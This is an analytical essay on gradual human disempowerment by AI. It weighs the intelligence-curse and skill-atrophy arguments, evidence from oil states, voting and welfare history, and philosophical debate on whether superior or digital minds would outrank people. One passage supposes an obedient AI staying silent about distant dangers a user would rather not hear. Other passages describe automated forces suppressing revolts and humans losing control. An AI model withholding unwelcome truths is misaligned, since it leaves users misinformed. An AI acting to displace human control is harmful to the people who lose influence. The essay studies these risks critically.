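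*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts with culture, because culture shapes the values people use to govern the economy and the state. In its account, bad culture leads to bad politics, then bad regulation, then faster adoption of AI. Its main evidence is the disputed claim that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. When researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election, those users' political attitudes hardly changed.

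*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) offers a simpler reason why correction might fail. Governments send emergency relief when an industry visibly collapses, while nobody deals with the slow loss of people's place in the economy. This seems plausible for the crane drivers, who leave a few at a time. It also implies that sudden mass redundancies might provoke a response that gradual ones would not.

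### Rich without influence

People could lose their influence without becoming poor, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. People may live better than today on income from shares or state payments, while directing less and less of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists from these cultures have better tools and reach more people than before, but the cultures remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot secure basic necessities or freedoms.

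Suppose people begin with all the income in an economy. If their income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, their share falls to 2 per cent, but they can buy twice as much bread if its price stays the same. Kulveit and colleagues consider even this an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to the ends it chose. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live might disagree. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that judging whether people have lost meaningful influence involves deciding which kinds of influence matter.

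Relative disempowerment becomes absolute when people lose a secure claim on things that machines also need, above all land and energy. If a family's state income of $50,000 rises by 2 per cent a year while the $20,000 cost of its food, heating and rent rises by 6 per cent, the family will be unable to pay for these after about 24 years. A government could prevent this by raising the payment in line with prices, so the decisive step is political, with the government either letting the payment fall behind or ceasing to protect what people own.

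Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital will not keep people powerful, because the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. But many of those landowners stayed rich for generations because the law kept protecting their estates. Their example shows that relative disempowerment need not become absolute.

### What a state gets back from a school

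In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states and large companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening to revolt.

Suppose a state spends $150,000 on a girl's schooling, and as a result she pays $6,000 a year more in tax for 40 years. The state gets back $240,000, ignoring interest. If a machine does the work she trained for, the state still pays for her schooling but gets nothing back. Drago and Laine use this argument to answer the common reply that parents will always want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but the state would have lost its financial reason to fund the school.

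Companies follow the same logic. Silicon Valley firms gave their engineers free meals and did their laundry because a rival might otherwise hire them. A firm that can run without engineers has no reason to employ them or offer them these benefits.

Drago and Laine argue that companies could do without ordinary people as customers, because they could trade with one another and with states, and because rich owners have expensive projects of their own, such as colonising Mars. As people lose their wages, their spending also has less influence on what companies produce.

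The intelligence curse is named after the resource curse, the tendency of many countries with oil or minerals to serve their citizens badly. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. A ruler funded by oil still needs human soldiers and officials, and he may invest in his people because the oil will run out one day. AI could replace the soldiers and officials too, and it keeps improving rather than running out. In 2022, taxes on companies brought in 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country. If that share rose towards the share that oil-rich states get from oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse was taking hold.

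Drago and Laine overstate their case when they write that powerful actors "don't care about you out of the goodness of their heart". Rich democracies spend large sums on retired and severely disabled people who will never repay them in tax. Drago and Laine could fairly answer that pensioners vote, and that workers support pensions because they expect to grow old. But this means that a state can go on paying people who bring in no revenue as long as those people can still remove the government. The lost return on schooling would then matter much less than whether votes still counted.

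The argument also leaves out how cheap it might become to support people. If meeting everybody's basic needs takes 20 per cent of today's output, it would take 0.4 per cent of an economy fifty times as large, unless land and energy became much more expensive. Owners who cared only slightly about other people might pay that.

In a companion essay in *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine concede that an incentive does not guarantee an outcome, because cultures and institutions have inertia. But they don't expect abundance to solve the problem, since neither greed nor rivalry between states has a natural stopping point. A state that spends its AI revenue on citizens may fall behind one that spends it on more AI. They borrow an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 study by MacInnes and colleagues of competition between states. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with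 it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron let states arm a large part of the population, and inequality fell. On this view rulers have limited freedom to be generous, because when weapons or machines work without ordinary people, states that neglect those people gain an advantage.

This matters more when competition is close. A state has very little choice about whether to feed its people if spending 0.4 per cent of its income on their food would make it lose a war. Most states today are not in that position, and many spend a far larger share of their income on things that do nothing for their defence.

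### Skills that nobody practises

A country that regretted handing over its ports and ministries might find that nobody remembered how to run them. Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that skills, like muscles, waste away without use. People will hand decisions to machines because the machines decide better, and by the time they want to decide for themselves again, they may be bad at it. Krook thinks this would happen even if the machines always acted in people's best interests.

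His evidence concerns much smaller losses than becoming unable to choose a government. In a survey of 319 office workers by Microsoft researchers, those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. In another study, a student said she could no longer spell because she relied on autocorrect. Both findings rely on self-reports, and the survey can't show that AI caused the difference in critical thinking.

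Krook compares humanity's future to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints someone to make another person's decisions. The singer Britney Spears lived under one for 13 years, and he suggests that humanity might also take a long time to find its own voice again. But Spears toured and performed complicated routines for much of that time. She had kept many of her skills but lacked a judge's permission to run her own life. Her case suggests that rules and powerful guardians can deny people control of their lives even when those people haven't lost their abilities.

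Lost skills are probably a real obstacle for whole organisations. Each generation of port workers, for example, learns from the one before. If no one had run a port for forty years, people could still learn the job from manuals, simulators or the machines, but their port would be slow and expensive for years, and shipping companies would go elsewhere. Krook's mechanism therefore makes it difficult for people to return to the work. It would be impossible only if someone also prevented them from trying, or if competitors punished every attempt.

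### Would people put up with it?

Both theories assume that people cannot or will not resist effectively. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual accounts, including gradual disempowerment and Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating harms, contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In these two accounts, he argues, society slides towards disaster with hardly any organised opposition, although revolts have repeatedly broken out in periods of disruptive technology.

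People also react to what they expect, so the belief that machines will make them redundant could set off strikes, bans or riots years before machines can replace them. Jedlička calls a reaction strong enough to redirect the technology a "social singularity". He sees early signs in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the workers machines displaced in the past.

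He adds that countries will not all take the same path. The European Union has long protected workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies. This counts against the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", because one large country that kept its people in charge would be an exception. Kulveit and colleagues worry, however, that countries that hold back will end up weaker than those that don't.

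Jedlička's historical cases support both sides. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, lost after the government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made breaking the machines punishable by death. The Hollywood writers won a contract that bars studios from forcing them to use AI, because the studios still needed writers and a five-month strike hurt them.

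The best answer to Jedlička may be that much of the correcting feedback he describes works because institutions need the people who resist. If institutions did not need them, a strike would do no damage, and an automated security force would not refuse to fire on protesters. Jedlička fairly objects that Kulveit and colleagues assume such a force could contain a revolution but say little about how.

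Their answer also covers only a revolt after people have become redundant. Jedlička expects trouble earlier, while the army still consists of people and strikes still do damage. Timing therefore matters a great deal. If wages held up until shortly before people became redundant, as they can in Korinek and Suh's model, people would keep much of their leverage until then but have little reason to use it for most of that time.

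Jedlička gives no probabilities. He accepts that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed uprising might strengthen the order it attacked. His critique shows that the scenario's outcome is less certain than it seems, but not that people would win.

### What obedient machines would change

Another objection is that even if institutions stop needing people, not everyone would lose power. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt supposes that every AI reliably does what its user wants, and that making it do so takes few resources. A shareholder could then ask her AI whether a planned reorganisation would leave her without a say, and vote against it if so. Wanting to keep her own power would be reason enough. Greenblatt does worry that some people would use AI to seize power from others,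 but he doubts that everyone would lose it.

Another participant asks for a believable account in which shareholders lose their purchasing power and no politician wins votes by promising to feed people instead of building more AI. A weakness of Kulveit and colleagues' paper is that it describes many pressures but gives no such account from beginning to end.

One of the paper's co-authors conceded that it had not directly addressed Greenblatt's objection, but replied that people may foresee a danger and still fail to avoid it if avoiding it requires agreement among rivals. Two governments may both know that automated armies are dangerous to their citizens, and each may build one because the other might. Good advice helps only if the advisers can also enforce an agreement. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes adds that an obedient AI will not make an unwise user wise. It may avoid mentioning distant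 dangers if the user doesn't want to hear about them.

Another reply is that most AI will serve institutions instead of individuals. A ministry's AI will follow the ministry's rules, and even a prime minister often has to serve the bureaucracy she nominally commands. Rulers can indeed lose their power and keep their titles. Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name, though he has no say in how ministers spend it. But English kings noticed they were losing power, and it took a civil war, the execution of Charles I and later the overthrow of James II to take it from them. Owners of obedient machines would probably notice too, and they would be much harder to overthrow.

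Greenblatt's objection is therefore convincing for owners, at least while they can control their machines. It is less convincing for a crane driver who owns no shares and depends on his vote for protection. His AI may explain clearly that he is losing influence but be unable to do anything about it.

Tom Davidson, who also studies AI risk, reaches a similar view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He guesses that this kind of disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. He also thinks that handing decisions to AI could be good if it shared people's aims, since human leaders are often selfish and incompetent. These are reasons to doubt that humanity as a whole would lose control without any particular person or group taking it. But the crane driver could lose his influence just as completely if it passed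 to the owners of the four companies.

Davidson also asks why people could not deal with the problems as they emerge. They could if the signs appeared while voters could still remove a government that ignored the problems. A slow decline in wages and public services might give voters time to act. They would have much less time if living standards kept rising until shortly before the state could do without its citizens.

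## What has happened to people whose rulers did not need them?

States that depend on oil revenue come closest to a test of whether rulers look after people only when they need them. Political scientists call them rentier states because they get most of their money from a resource and little from taxing their citizens' work. If rulers do behave this way, people in these states should fare badly, and the theory of the intelligence curse assumes that they usually do.

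Oman and Equatorial Guinea each took in slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the early 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares child deaths in the two countries. In Oman, deaths per 1,000 live births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, still above the sub-Saharan average of 89. The paper uses the word "child" for one country and "infant" for the other, but both figures look like deaths before the age of five.

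The comparison is a little unfair to Equatorial Guinea, which had no large oil revenue until the mid-1990s, while Oman began exporting oil in 1967. But after about fifteen years of oil money, Equatorial Guinea's children were still dying at twelve times the Omani rate. Neither ruler depended on his people's taxes, so a need for taxpayers can't explain why Oman's ruler built clinics.

### Fear of revolt

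Oman's government spent little on its people in the first years of oil exports. Sultan Said bin Taimur, the ruler at the time, gave 75 per cent of his 1968 budget to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. He believed that schools produced rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

In 1965 rebels in Oman's southern region of Dhofar rose up against the sultan. They turned openly Marxist in 1968 and set out to take the whole country. When a second group attacked the armed forces in the north in 1970, the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing. Within days Qaboos was ordering schools, clinics and water supplies. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. British diplomatic records show that Qaboos and his advisers saw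 development as a way to head off a revolution. He also kept fighting the rebels. Defence and security still took 45 per cent of the budget in 1975, and his army had beaten the rebels by 1976.

Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern across the world. They counted a country as threatened if experts judged that an organised movement with a mass following posed a substantial danger to the regime. They compared each threatened country with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of unthreatened countries that had followed a similar path until the threat appeared. In oil-rich states facing a movement that sought to take over the central government, secondary-school enrolment over the next 15 years was 15 percentage points higher than in the blend. Separatist movements made no clear difference to enrolment in oil-rich states. Threats to the central government also made no clear difference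 in countries without much oil, perhaps because those governments could not pay for both schools and soldiers.

The enrolment figure comes from only nine countries, and the pattern was clear only for left-wing movements, which usually demand redistribution. Neglect may also cause revolts, which makes it harder to tell cause from effect. Still, the Omani records show a ruler's motives in unusual detail, and they fit the statistics.

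In Oman, people whose work brought the sultan almost nothing got schools from his son because they were dangerous. This refutes the claim that rulers provide only for people who are useful to them. It is less reassuring about the future, because a ruler with automated soldiers would have less reason to fear a revolt. Oman's later history is more encouraging, since the government has kept providing generous public services even though left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the end of the 1970s. Eibl and Hertog think welfare programmes last partly because withdrawing them would give opponents a cause to unite around, so the government may still have some fear of the public.

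### Oil and the vote

Norway is the standard example of a country that found oil and shared the proceeds. The state puts its oil revenue into an investment fund and aims to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund's value a year. In late 2025 the fund was worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for every Norwegian. When companies struck oil in 1969, Norway had been an independent democracy since 1905 and already had fairly honest officials, working courts and newspapers that scrutinized both.

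Norway's government still depends heavily on taxpayers, because most adults work and the fund pays for only about a quarter of public spending. Norway therefore shows that voters who already have power can keep control of a windfall, but not that a state will look after people it doesn't need.

Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, found some sign of this elsewhere. They studied 12 developing countries, which excluded Norway, and again used synthetic controls. They estimated that after the year in which the rate of new oil discoveries peaked, democracy scores were on average 8 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been. Vietnam stayed a one-party state while its blend of comparison countries became democratic. India and Colombia, the only two that were strong democracies beforehand, showed no significant change.

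Masi and Ricciuti suggest that rulers tighten control when they expect less new oil, and that democratic checks can prevent this. They did not test that explanation, and two democracies are very few to generalize from.

Some researchers doubt that oil harms democracy at all. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 to follow countries over time, instead of just comparing oil states with others. Such comparisons can mislead, because a country may have been a dictatorship long before anyone drilled there. They found no systematic evidence that oil made countries less democratic.

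*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the link between oil and democracy depended on the period. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. The difference was fivefold when the paper counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers.

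Their reply is convincing because the timing of the break fits the theory. Oil is supposed to free rulers from depending on their taxpayers, and it could hardly do that while the profits went to foreign companies.

If oil money weakens democracy, losing it should help democracy. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, examined 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After fifteen years, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points more than the general trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell by about 10 per cent of GDP over the first decade, while protests increased and elections became more competitive. Masi and Ricciuti's apparently opposite finding can be consistent with this one because it concerns peaks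 in oil discoveries, which usually come long before peaks in production. In the years after a discovery peak, a government's oil income may still be growing.

A government that runs short of oil money needs taxpayers again, but it also has less to spend on soldiers and favours. The study can't separate these two causes of the change. The countries also remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

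Specialists still disagree about whether oil wealth holds back democracy. Cassidy (2019), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, used the location of the sedimentary basins where oil can form, which no government chooses, and found that oil production holds back both democracy and the state's ability to collect taxes. Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, reports that across more than 3,800 oil fields the harm appears where oil is cheap to extract and fades where extraction is difficult, as one would expect if easy profits were to blame. But O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy and political freedom. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think that researchers have mistaken events particular to the Middle East and North Africa for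 a worldwide curse. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled the earlier studies and found a negative link overall that varied a good deal between regions.

On balance, the evidence suggests that oil has done some harm to democracy, at least since 1980. There is much less evidence on whether it leaves people hungry. Cassidy found that oil raised average income even as it held democracy back. Omanis got schools and hospitals but no say in who governed them, so they are closer to being rich without influence than to being abandoned.

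The Gulf states also show that being needed may not protect people. In Qatar, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do almost all the work in private firms. Citizens, whose labour the state could largely do without, get free schooling, free health care and well-paid government jobs. Foreign builders and cleaners are not allowed to form unions, and the state can send them home. Work gives people leverage only if they are hard to replace, and recruiters can easily find another builder in Nepal. Citizens are protected because they belong to a small group whose support the ruling family relies on.

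### Soldiers, votes and taxes on the rich

Harari's argument that elites cared for the masses because they needed soldiers fits some of the history of voting. Britain began conscripting men in 1916. Two years later Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, lowered the age to 19 for those who had served in the war, and took the vote away from most conscientious objectors for five years. Sweden brought in general conscription in 1901. Campaigners there then demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote", and most Swedish men got the vote in 1909.

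Elsewhere, military service did not reliably bring political rights and was not always required for them. Russia made men of every class liable for military service in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906, after a revolution. More than a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, yet twenty years later fewer than 7 per cent of Black adults in Mississippi were registered to vote. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 with no thought of sending them to fight.

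Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen compared rival explanations for voting reforms in Europe between 1820 and 1938 in a 2014 study. Governments were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in other countries, which suggests they feared the same at home. The evidence that war led to reform was weaker. Adam Przeworski, who collected data on voting rights across the world, concluded in 2009 that poorer men usually won the vote by threatening unrest, while women more often got it because parties wanted their support. A party competing for votes has a reason to court people whether or not the state needs them as workers or soldiers.

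In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage followed tax rates in twenty countries over two centuries and found that governments taxed the rich heavily when they fought wars with mass armies. Voting rights for poorer people and high inequality were not enough on their own. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918, while countries that stayed out of the First World War raised theirs much less.

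Scheve and Stasavage explain high wartime taxes on the rich mainly by an argument about fairness. People said that if the state took poor men's lives while the rich stayed at home and profited, it should take the rich men's money too. That is a moral argument as well as a threat, so leverage doesn't fully explain the taxes. But the argument still depends on usefulness, because the soldiers' claim came from what they had given, and people who contribute nothing to a war or an economy could not make the same claim.

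The decline of mass armies gives a rough test of what happens when a state stops needing soldiers. Scheve, Stasavage and Massimiliano Onorato argued in 2014 that railways had made huge armies possible and that precise modern weapons later made them less useful. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973, and its top income tax rate, which was above 90 per cent for most of the 1950s, is now 37 per cent. Yet no Western democracy took votes away from men it no longer called up. Ordinary people also kept most of their benefits, and public social spending in the OECD countries rose from about 15 per cent of GDP in 1980 to about 21 per cent in the early 2020s, partly because their populations grew older. The test is limited, though, because these people were still working and paying tax.

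### Pensioners and disabled people

Britain's first state pension, introduced in 1909, paid five shillings a week to poor people over 70. Most recipients were women, who could not vote in parliamentary elections, so the obvious explanation for why rich countries support pensioners, that pensioners vote, does not fully explain it. Many of the women's sons could vote, though, and the pension relieved them of some of the cost of keeping their mothers.

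Old people's pensions may depend less on their votes than it seems. A 2004 study by Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990. After allowing for income and the age of the population, it found that democracies and dictatorships spent about the same share of national income on pensions. Dictatorships differed in other ways, such as torturing and censoring people more. Dictators may pay pensions to keep workers loyal or avoid unrest rather than out of kindness, but the finding is still hard to reconcile with the idea that only the vote protects pensioners.

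Workers support pensions because they expect to grow old. People who lost their jobs to machines could still support pensions for the same reason, but this would protect them only if their votes still decided how the state spent its money, because the owners of the machines could pay for their own old age.

A child born unable to speak or feed herself is a better test of sympathy and law, because few voters expect to become like her. Until the 1970s, many American schools refused such children. Parents in Pennsylvania sued, and in 1972 the state agreed to educate every child with an intellectual disability. Congress found that schools were shutting out a million disabled children entirely, and passed a national law in 1975. Nobody expected most children with the most severe disabilities to repay the cost in taxes. They got an education because their parents loved them and judges applied a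 general principle of equal treatment. But the parents also had jobs and votes, and the government obeyed the courts.

Between January 1940 and August 1941, German officials and doctors gassed about 70,000 psychiatric patients and disabled people, whom Nazi propaganda called "useless eaters". Asylum directors had to report what work each patient did, and those who worked well were more likely to survive. Killing the patients was still murder under German law, but nobody enforced the law. In August 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, preached against the killings. He warned that if the state could kill people for being unproductive, it could also kill wounded soldiers, and everyone else once they grew old.

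Hitler halted the gassing three weeks later, though historians disagree about how much the sermon had to do with it. Nazi leaders wanted to punish Galen but feared losing the support of Catholics during the war. Doctors and nurses kept killing patients less visibly, with drugs and starvation. So the patients' only effective defenders were people the regime needed, and even they achieved little.

The killing of disabled people to save money is the grimmest evidence for the claim that protection follows usefulness. But the killers also believed that disabled lives were worth less, and most states that could have saved money this way never did. In ordinary times, sympathy, law and other people's self-interest together seem to protect those who can't work. Sympathy is often the motive, but the people with the power to act on it have usually been relatives, voters and officials whom the state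 could not easily do without.

### Nobody has been able to do without everyone

In all these cases, the rulers still needed somebody. Sultan Said could ignore the herders of Dhofar, but he needed his family and his British officers, and they removed him. Equatorial Guinea's president can neglect most of his people because foreign engineers pump the oil, foreign workers buy the petrol, and loyal soldiers guard the palace. The American parents who sued for their children's schooling were workers and taxpayers.

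Past cases can therefore show what happens when rulers need some people but not others. They refute the claim that nobody ever protects the useless, but they can't show whether sympathy and law would hold if the people who act on them also lost their leverage, everywhere at once.

The meanness of past rulers may also be a poor guide to what the owners of very productive machines would do, because those owners might be able to support everyone almost for free. No past government could have done that. Every ruler who fed people he did not need had to give up something he wanted. Britain, for example, raised taxes sharply in 1909 and 1910, partly to pay for its new pensions.

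## Does being surpassed lower a human being's moral worth, or justify replacement?

The moral version of the argument holds that the existence of better minds would make people actually matter less. The record of past governments has no bearing on this claim, because a ruler can starve people who are worth as much as he is.

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), the philosopher Immanuel Kant distinguished price from dignity. A thing with a price can be replaced by something equivalent, but a thing with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. Kant wrote that skill and diligence in work have a market price, and that wit and a lively imagination also have a price because people enjoy them. Keeping a promise, or helping others on principle, has an inner worth. A machine that translated better than the hospital translator and told better jokes could therefore lower the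 price of nearly everything the hospital pays her for without lowering her dignity.

The moral version of the argument moves from a person's economic value to her dignity when "a machine can replace her at work" becomes "a machine can replace her". The step is easy to miss because people use the word "value" for both. Harari took it when he went from discussing people with no economic or political usefulness to asking what was so sacred about them.

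Kant thought people have dignity because they can act for moral reasons, and a machine might come to have more of that ability. This would not give the machine more dignity if, as Ralf Bader argues in *The dignity of humanity*, Kant's dignity is a status and not an amount of value. Kant's test for a principle of action is whether everyone could act on it, and on Bader's reading, to have dignity is to belong to that "everyone". A cleverer being could not belong to it more, just as a well-informed voter is no more registered to vote than an uninformed one.

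### A line or a scale

People who don't accept Kant's theory still have to explain why killing a person is worse than killing a mouse. Most cite reason, self-awareness or the ability to plan. But if these abilities give people a higher moral status than mice, beings with far more of them might have a higher moral status than people.

Jeff McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, uses the term "supra-persons" for beings whose mental powers would exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the cleverest animals. He was thinking of genetically enhanced humans, but the same question arises about conscious machines.

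Philosophers call a being's place in this ordering its moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* uses "full moral status" for the highest degree, which most people assume every adult human has. The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks a being crosses the threshold for it once it has enough practical reason to be accountable to others, and that reasoning better doesn't raise its status further. Human beings already differ greatly in how well they reason, but few people think the best reasoners have stronger rights.

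On a scalar view, by contrast, worth keeps rising with ability. Supra-persons would then have greater worth than people, but a shrewd surgeon would also have greater worth than a foolish one. McMahan says he knows of nobody who thinks a person's protection against being sacrificed rises in proportion to an ability.

Thresholds for moral status have their own difficulty, because a being just below the threshold misses the higher status by a trivial amount. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* answers that crossing the threshold changes a being's status moderately, not radically. That makes a threshold between animals and people easier to defend, but it may also make another threshold above people easier to accept.

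Nicholas Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that there is probably a level of moral status above that of persons. He notes that philosophers commonly recognise three levels, for rocks, animals that can feel, and persons. Practical reason has no upper limit, so he thinks it unlikely that the levels stop at ours. He compares moral status to a language school that sorts students into three classes. Students in the intermediate class differ in how much Spanish they know, but a student who improves enough moves up. Similarly, people might all count equally because the differences between them are small compared with what is possible.

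The argument generalises from only three levels, which Agar admits is a weakness. Rocks hardly belong on the list, since nothing can go well or badly for a rock. Without them, the only step left is from animals to persons, and some philosophers deny that persons have a higher status. Douglas (2012) explains in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* that David DeGrazia tentatively holds that all beings who can feel have the same status. On this view, we should normally save a person before a dog because the person has more at stake.

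Buchanan also asks what a higher status would be based on, since nobody has managed to describe that basis. Agar replies that we shouldn't expect to understand it, because anyone who fully grasped the higher kind of reasoning could do it and would already have the higher status. He would defer to sincere beings much cleverer than us, as a weak student of mathematics defers to a strong one. But the weak student can usually ask for a proof, and the strong student gains nothing from being believed.

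McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that having more of the abilities we already have would not raise a being's moral status. He thinks entirely new abilities might, such as experiencing another creature's feelings directly while reflecting on them. He finds the idea of a single threshold of moral status, with all humans above it and no higher threshold, "too congenial to be true". His concern about self-interest is fair, but it applies equally to intelligent people who argue that intelligence earns a higher status. McMahan concedes that his speculations prove nothing.

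Even if he is right, ordinary people might lose little of their protection against being killed. He supposes that killing one innocent person would be permissible only if it were the only way to save about a thousand others from murder. If the others were supra-persons, he suggests, saving 900 or 950 might be enough, and killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or 2,000 ordinary people.

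### Two test cases

McMahan's main subject is people who are conscious but whose mental abilities and potential are no greater than those of the most developed animals. The philosopher Eva Kittay has questioned what it means to suppose such people exist. If they do, they fall below any threshold for moral worth that requires practical reason. Yet almost nobody thinks a surgeon may kill one of them for organs, even to save several others, while many people think he may kill a chimpanzee. McMahan believes no one has reconciled these two judgements.

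The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes several ways to give full moral status to people with severe cognitive limitations. Philosophers can base status on an attribute that more humans share, such as the capacity to feel. They can extend full status by "courtesy" or "proxy" to those who lack the usual attribute. Or they can stop basing status on individual attributes. But status held by courtesy seems precarious, and if the capacity to feel is enough, many animals have full status too. McMahan sees that as a reason to treat animals better, and he thinks consistency should move campaigners for people with severe cognitive limitations to give up meat.

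Basing moral worth on membership of the human species would protect every human being, whatever machines could do. McMahan objects that embryos are human too, and many people accept that we may sometimes use them in ways we may not use an adult. He also finds it odd that we might need a biologist to tell us whether a supra-person belonged to our species before we knew how to treat her.

Other philosophers base special duties on relationships, which explain why a father owes more to his own daughter than to a stranger's but are a poor basis for worth itself. If people mattered only because others were attached to them, the bedridden tenant whose nephew stopped paying her rent would be worth less than a neighbour with a loving family. The social version of the argument would then imply the moral version, because people whom nobody valued would be worth less.

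Disability is the hardest case for the scalar view. If having a better mind gives a being greater moral worth, people with severe cognitive disabilities must already be worth less than everyone else. Those who find that conclusion repugnant have good grounds to reject the claim that machines with better minds would be worth more than us. McMahan recognises this connection, but he points out that anyone who finds it plausible that supra-persons would have a higher status has some reason to think that mental ability affects status.

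The other test case is an AI that proves theorems and comforts patients but has no experiences. If moral worth requires the capacity to feel, this AI has no moral worth, however clever it is. If moral worth requires only practical reason, whether the AI has it depends on whether a system can act for reasons without experiencing anything, which philosophers dispute.

| What worth depends on | Person with a severe cognitive disability | Conscious machine far more able than people | Brilliant AI without experience |
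|---|---|---|---|
| Enough practical reason | May fall below the line | Equal to people | Disputed |
| The capacity to feel | Equal | Equal | None |
| Amount of mental ability | Less than other people | More than people | More than people, unless experience is also required |
| Membership of the human species | Equal | None on this ground | None on this ground |
| Relationships | Varies with how others feel | Varies | Some, if people are attached to it |

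The evidence that machines have surpassed people concerns what the machines produce. If a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, the proof would show great mathematical ability, but not that anything matters to the machine. A machine could therefore surpass people in mathematics and have no moral worth.

### Does rank protect people?

Even on a scalar view, being surpassed would not lower anyone's worth. The translator can reason, love and suffer just as much after the hospital buys its machine as before. If her worth depends on those capacities, it stays the same even though her rank falls.

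The moral version is true only if rank itself matters, and Agar argues that it might. He distinguishes supreme emergencies from supreme opportunities. In an emergency, he thinks, it can be right to sacrifice a few power-station workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town, but we may not kill people in medical experiments just to gain a great benefit. He considers whether people have this protection because they can reason or because they have the highest status of anyone involved. If it depends on status, people would lose it as soon as a superior being existed, even though nothing about them had changed.

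He prefers the explanation by rank because we already feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys to find treatments for people. These examples are weak. We can explain why rabbits may eat carrots without appealing to rank, since nothing is bad for a carrot. Many people think that painful experiments on monkeys are wrong, and those who accept them may do so because of abilities that monkeys lack. If rank were decisive, chimpanzees might gain our present protection simply because humans died out, which is hard to believe.

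Agar himself concludes that it would be wrong to create beings of higher status. He assumes they would treat us exactly as we deserved, and that this would include sacrificing some of us for their benefit. He thinks they would be especially needy, and that we can avoid having to meet their needs by not creating them.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, disputes Agar's inference that ordinary people would be worse off living alongside superior beings because monkeys are worse off living alongside people. People often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar's superior beings never do wrong. If morality required them to compensate us for the harm they did, we might lose nothing overall.

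Douglas adds that the good in the superior beings' own lives might outweigh the harm to us. He imagines an observer who can add people to a world that contains every other animal. The other animals would suffer as a result, yet it isn't clear that adding people would be wrong. Most readers are glad that people exist, which makes them poor judges of the example. But it shows that Agar can't settle the question by looking only at what happens to those who were there first.

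### Equal worth and scarce energy

People could also lose out to machines with no greater moral worth than their own. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call a being with higher moral status than a human a "super-patient", and a being that gets far more well-being from the same resources a "super-beneficiary". Their draft paper *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) discusses mostly super-beneficiaries, because the argument then needs only the assumption that conscious machines could matter as much as people.

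They describe many ways in which a digital mind might need fewer resources than a person to benefit as much. It needs no house or hospital. On fast hardware, it might experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Its designers might remove the boredom that dulls human pleasures. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, its designers could give it desires that are trivial to satisfy, such as a desire that someone press a particular red button at least once.

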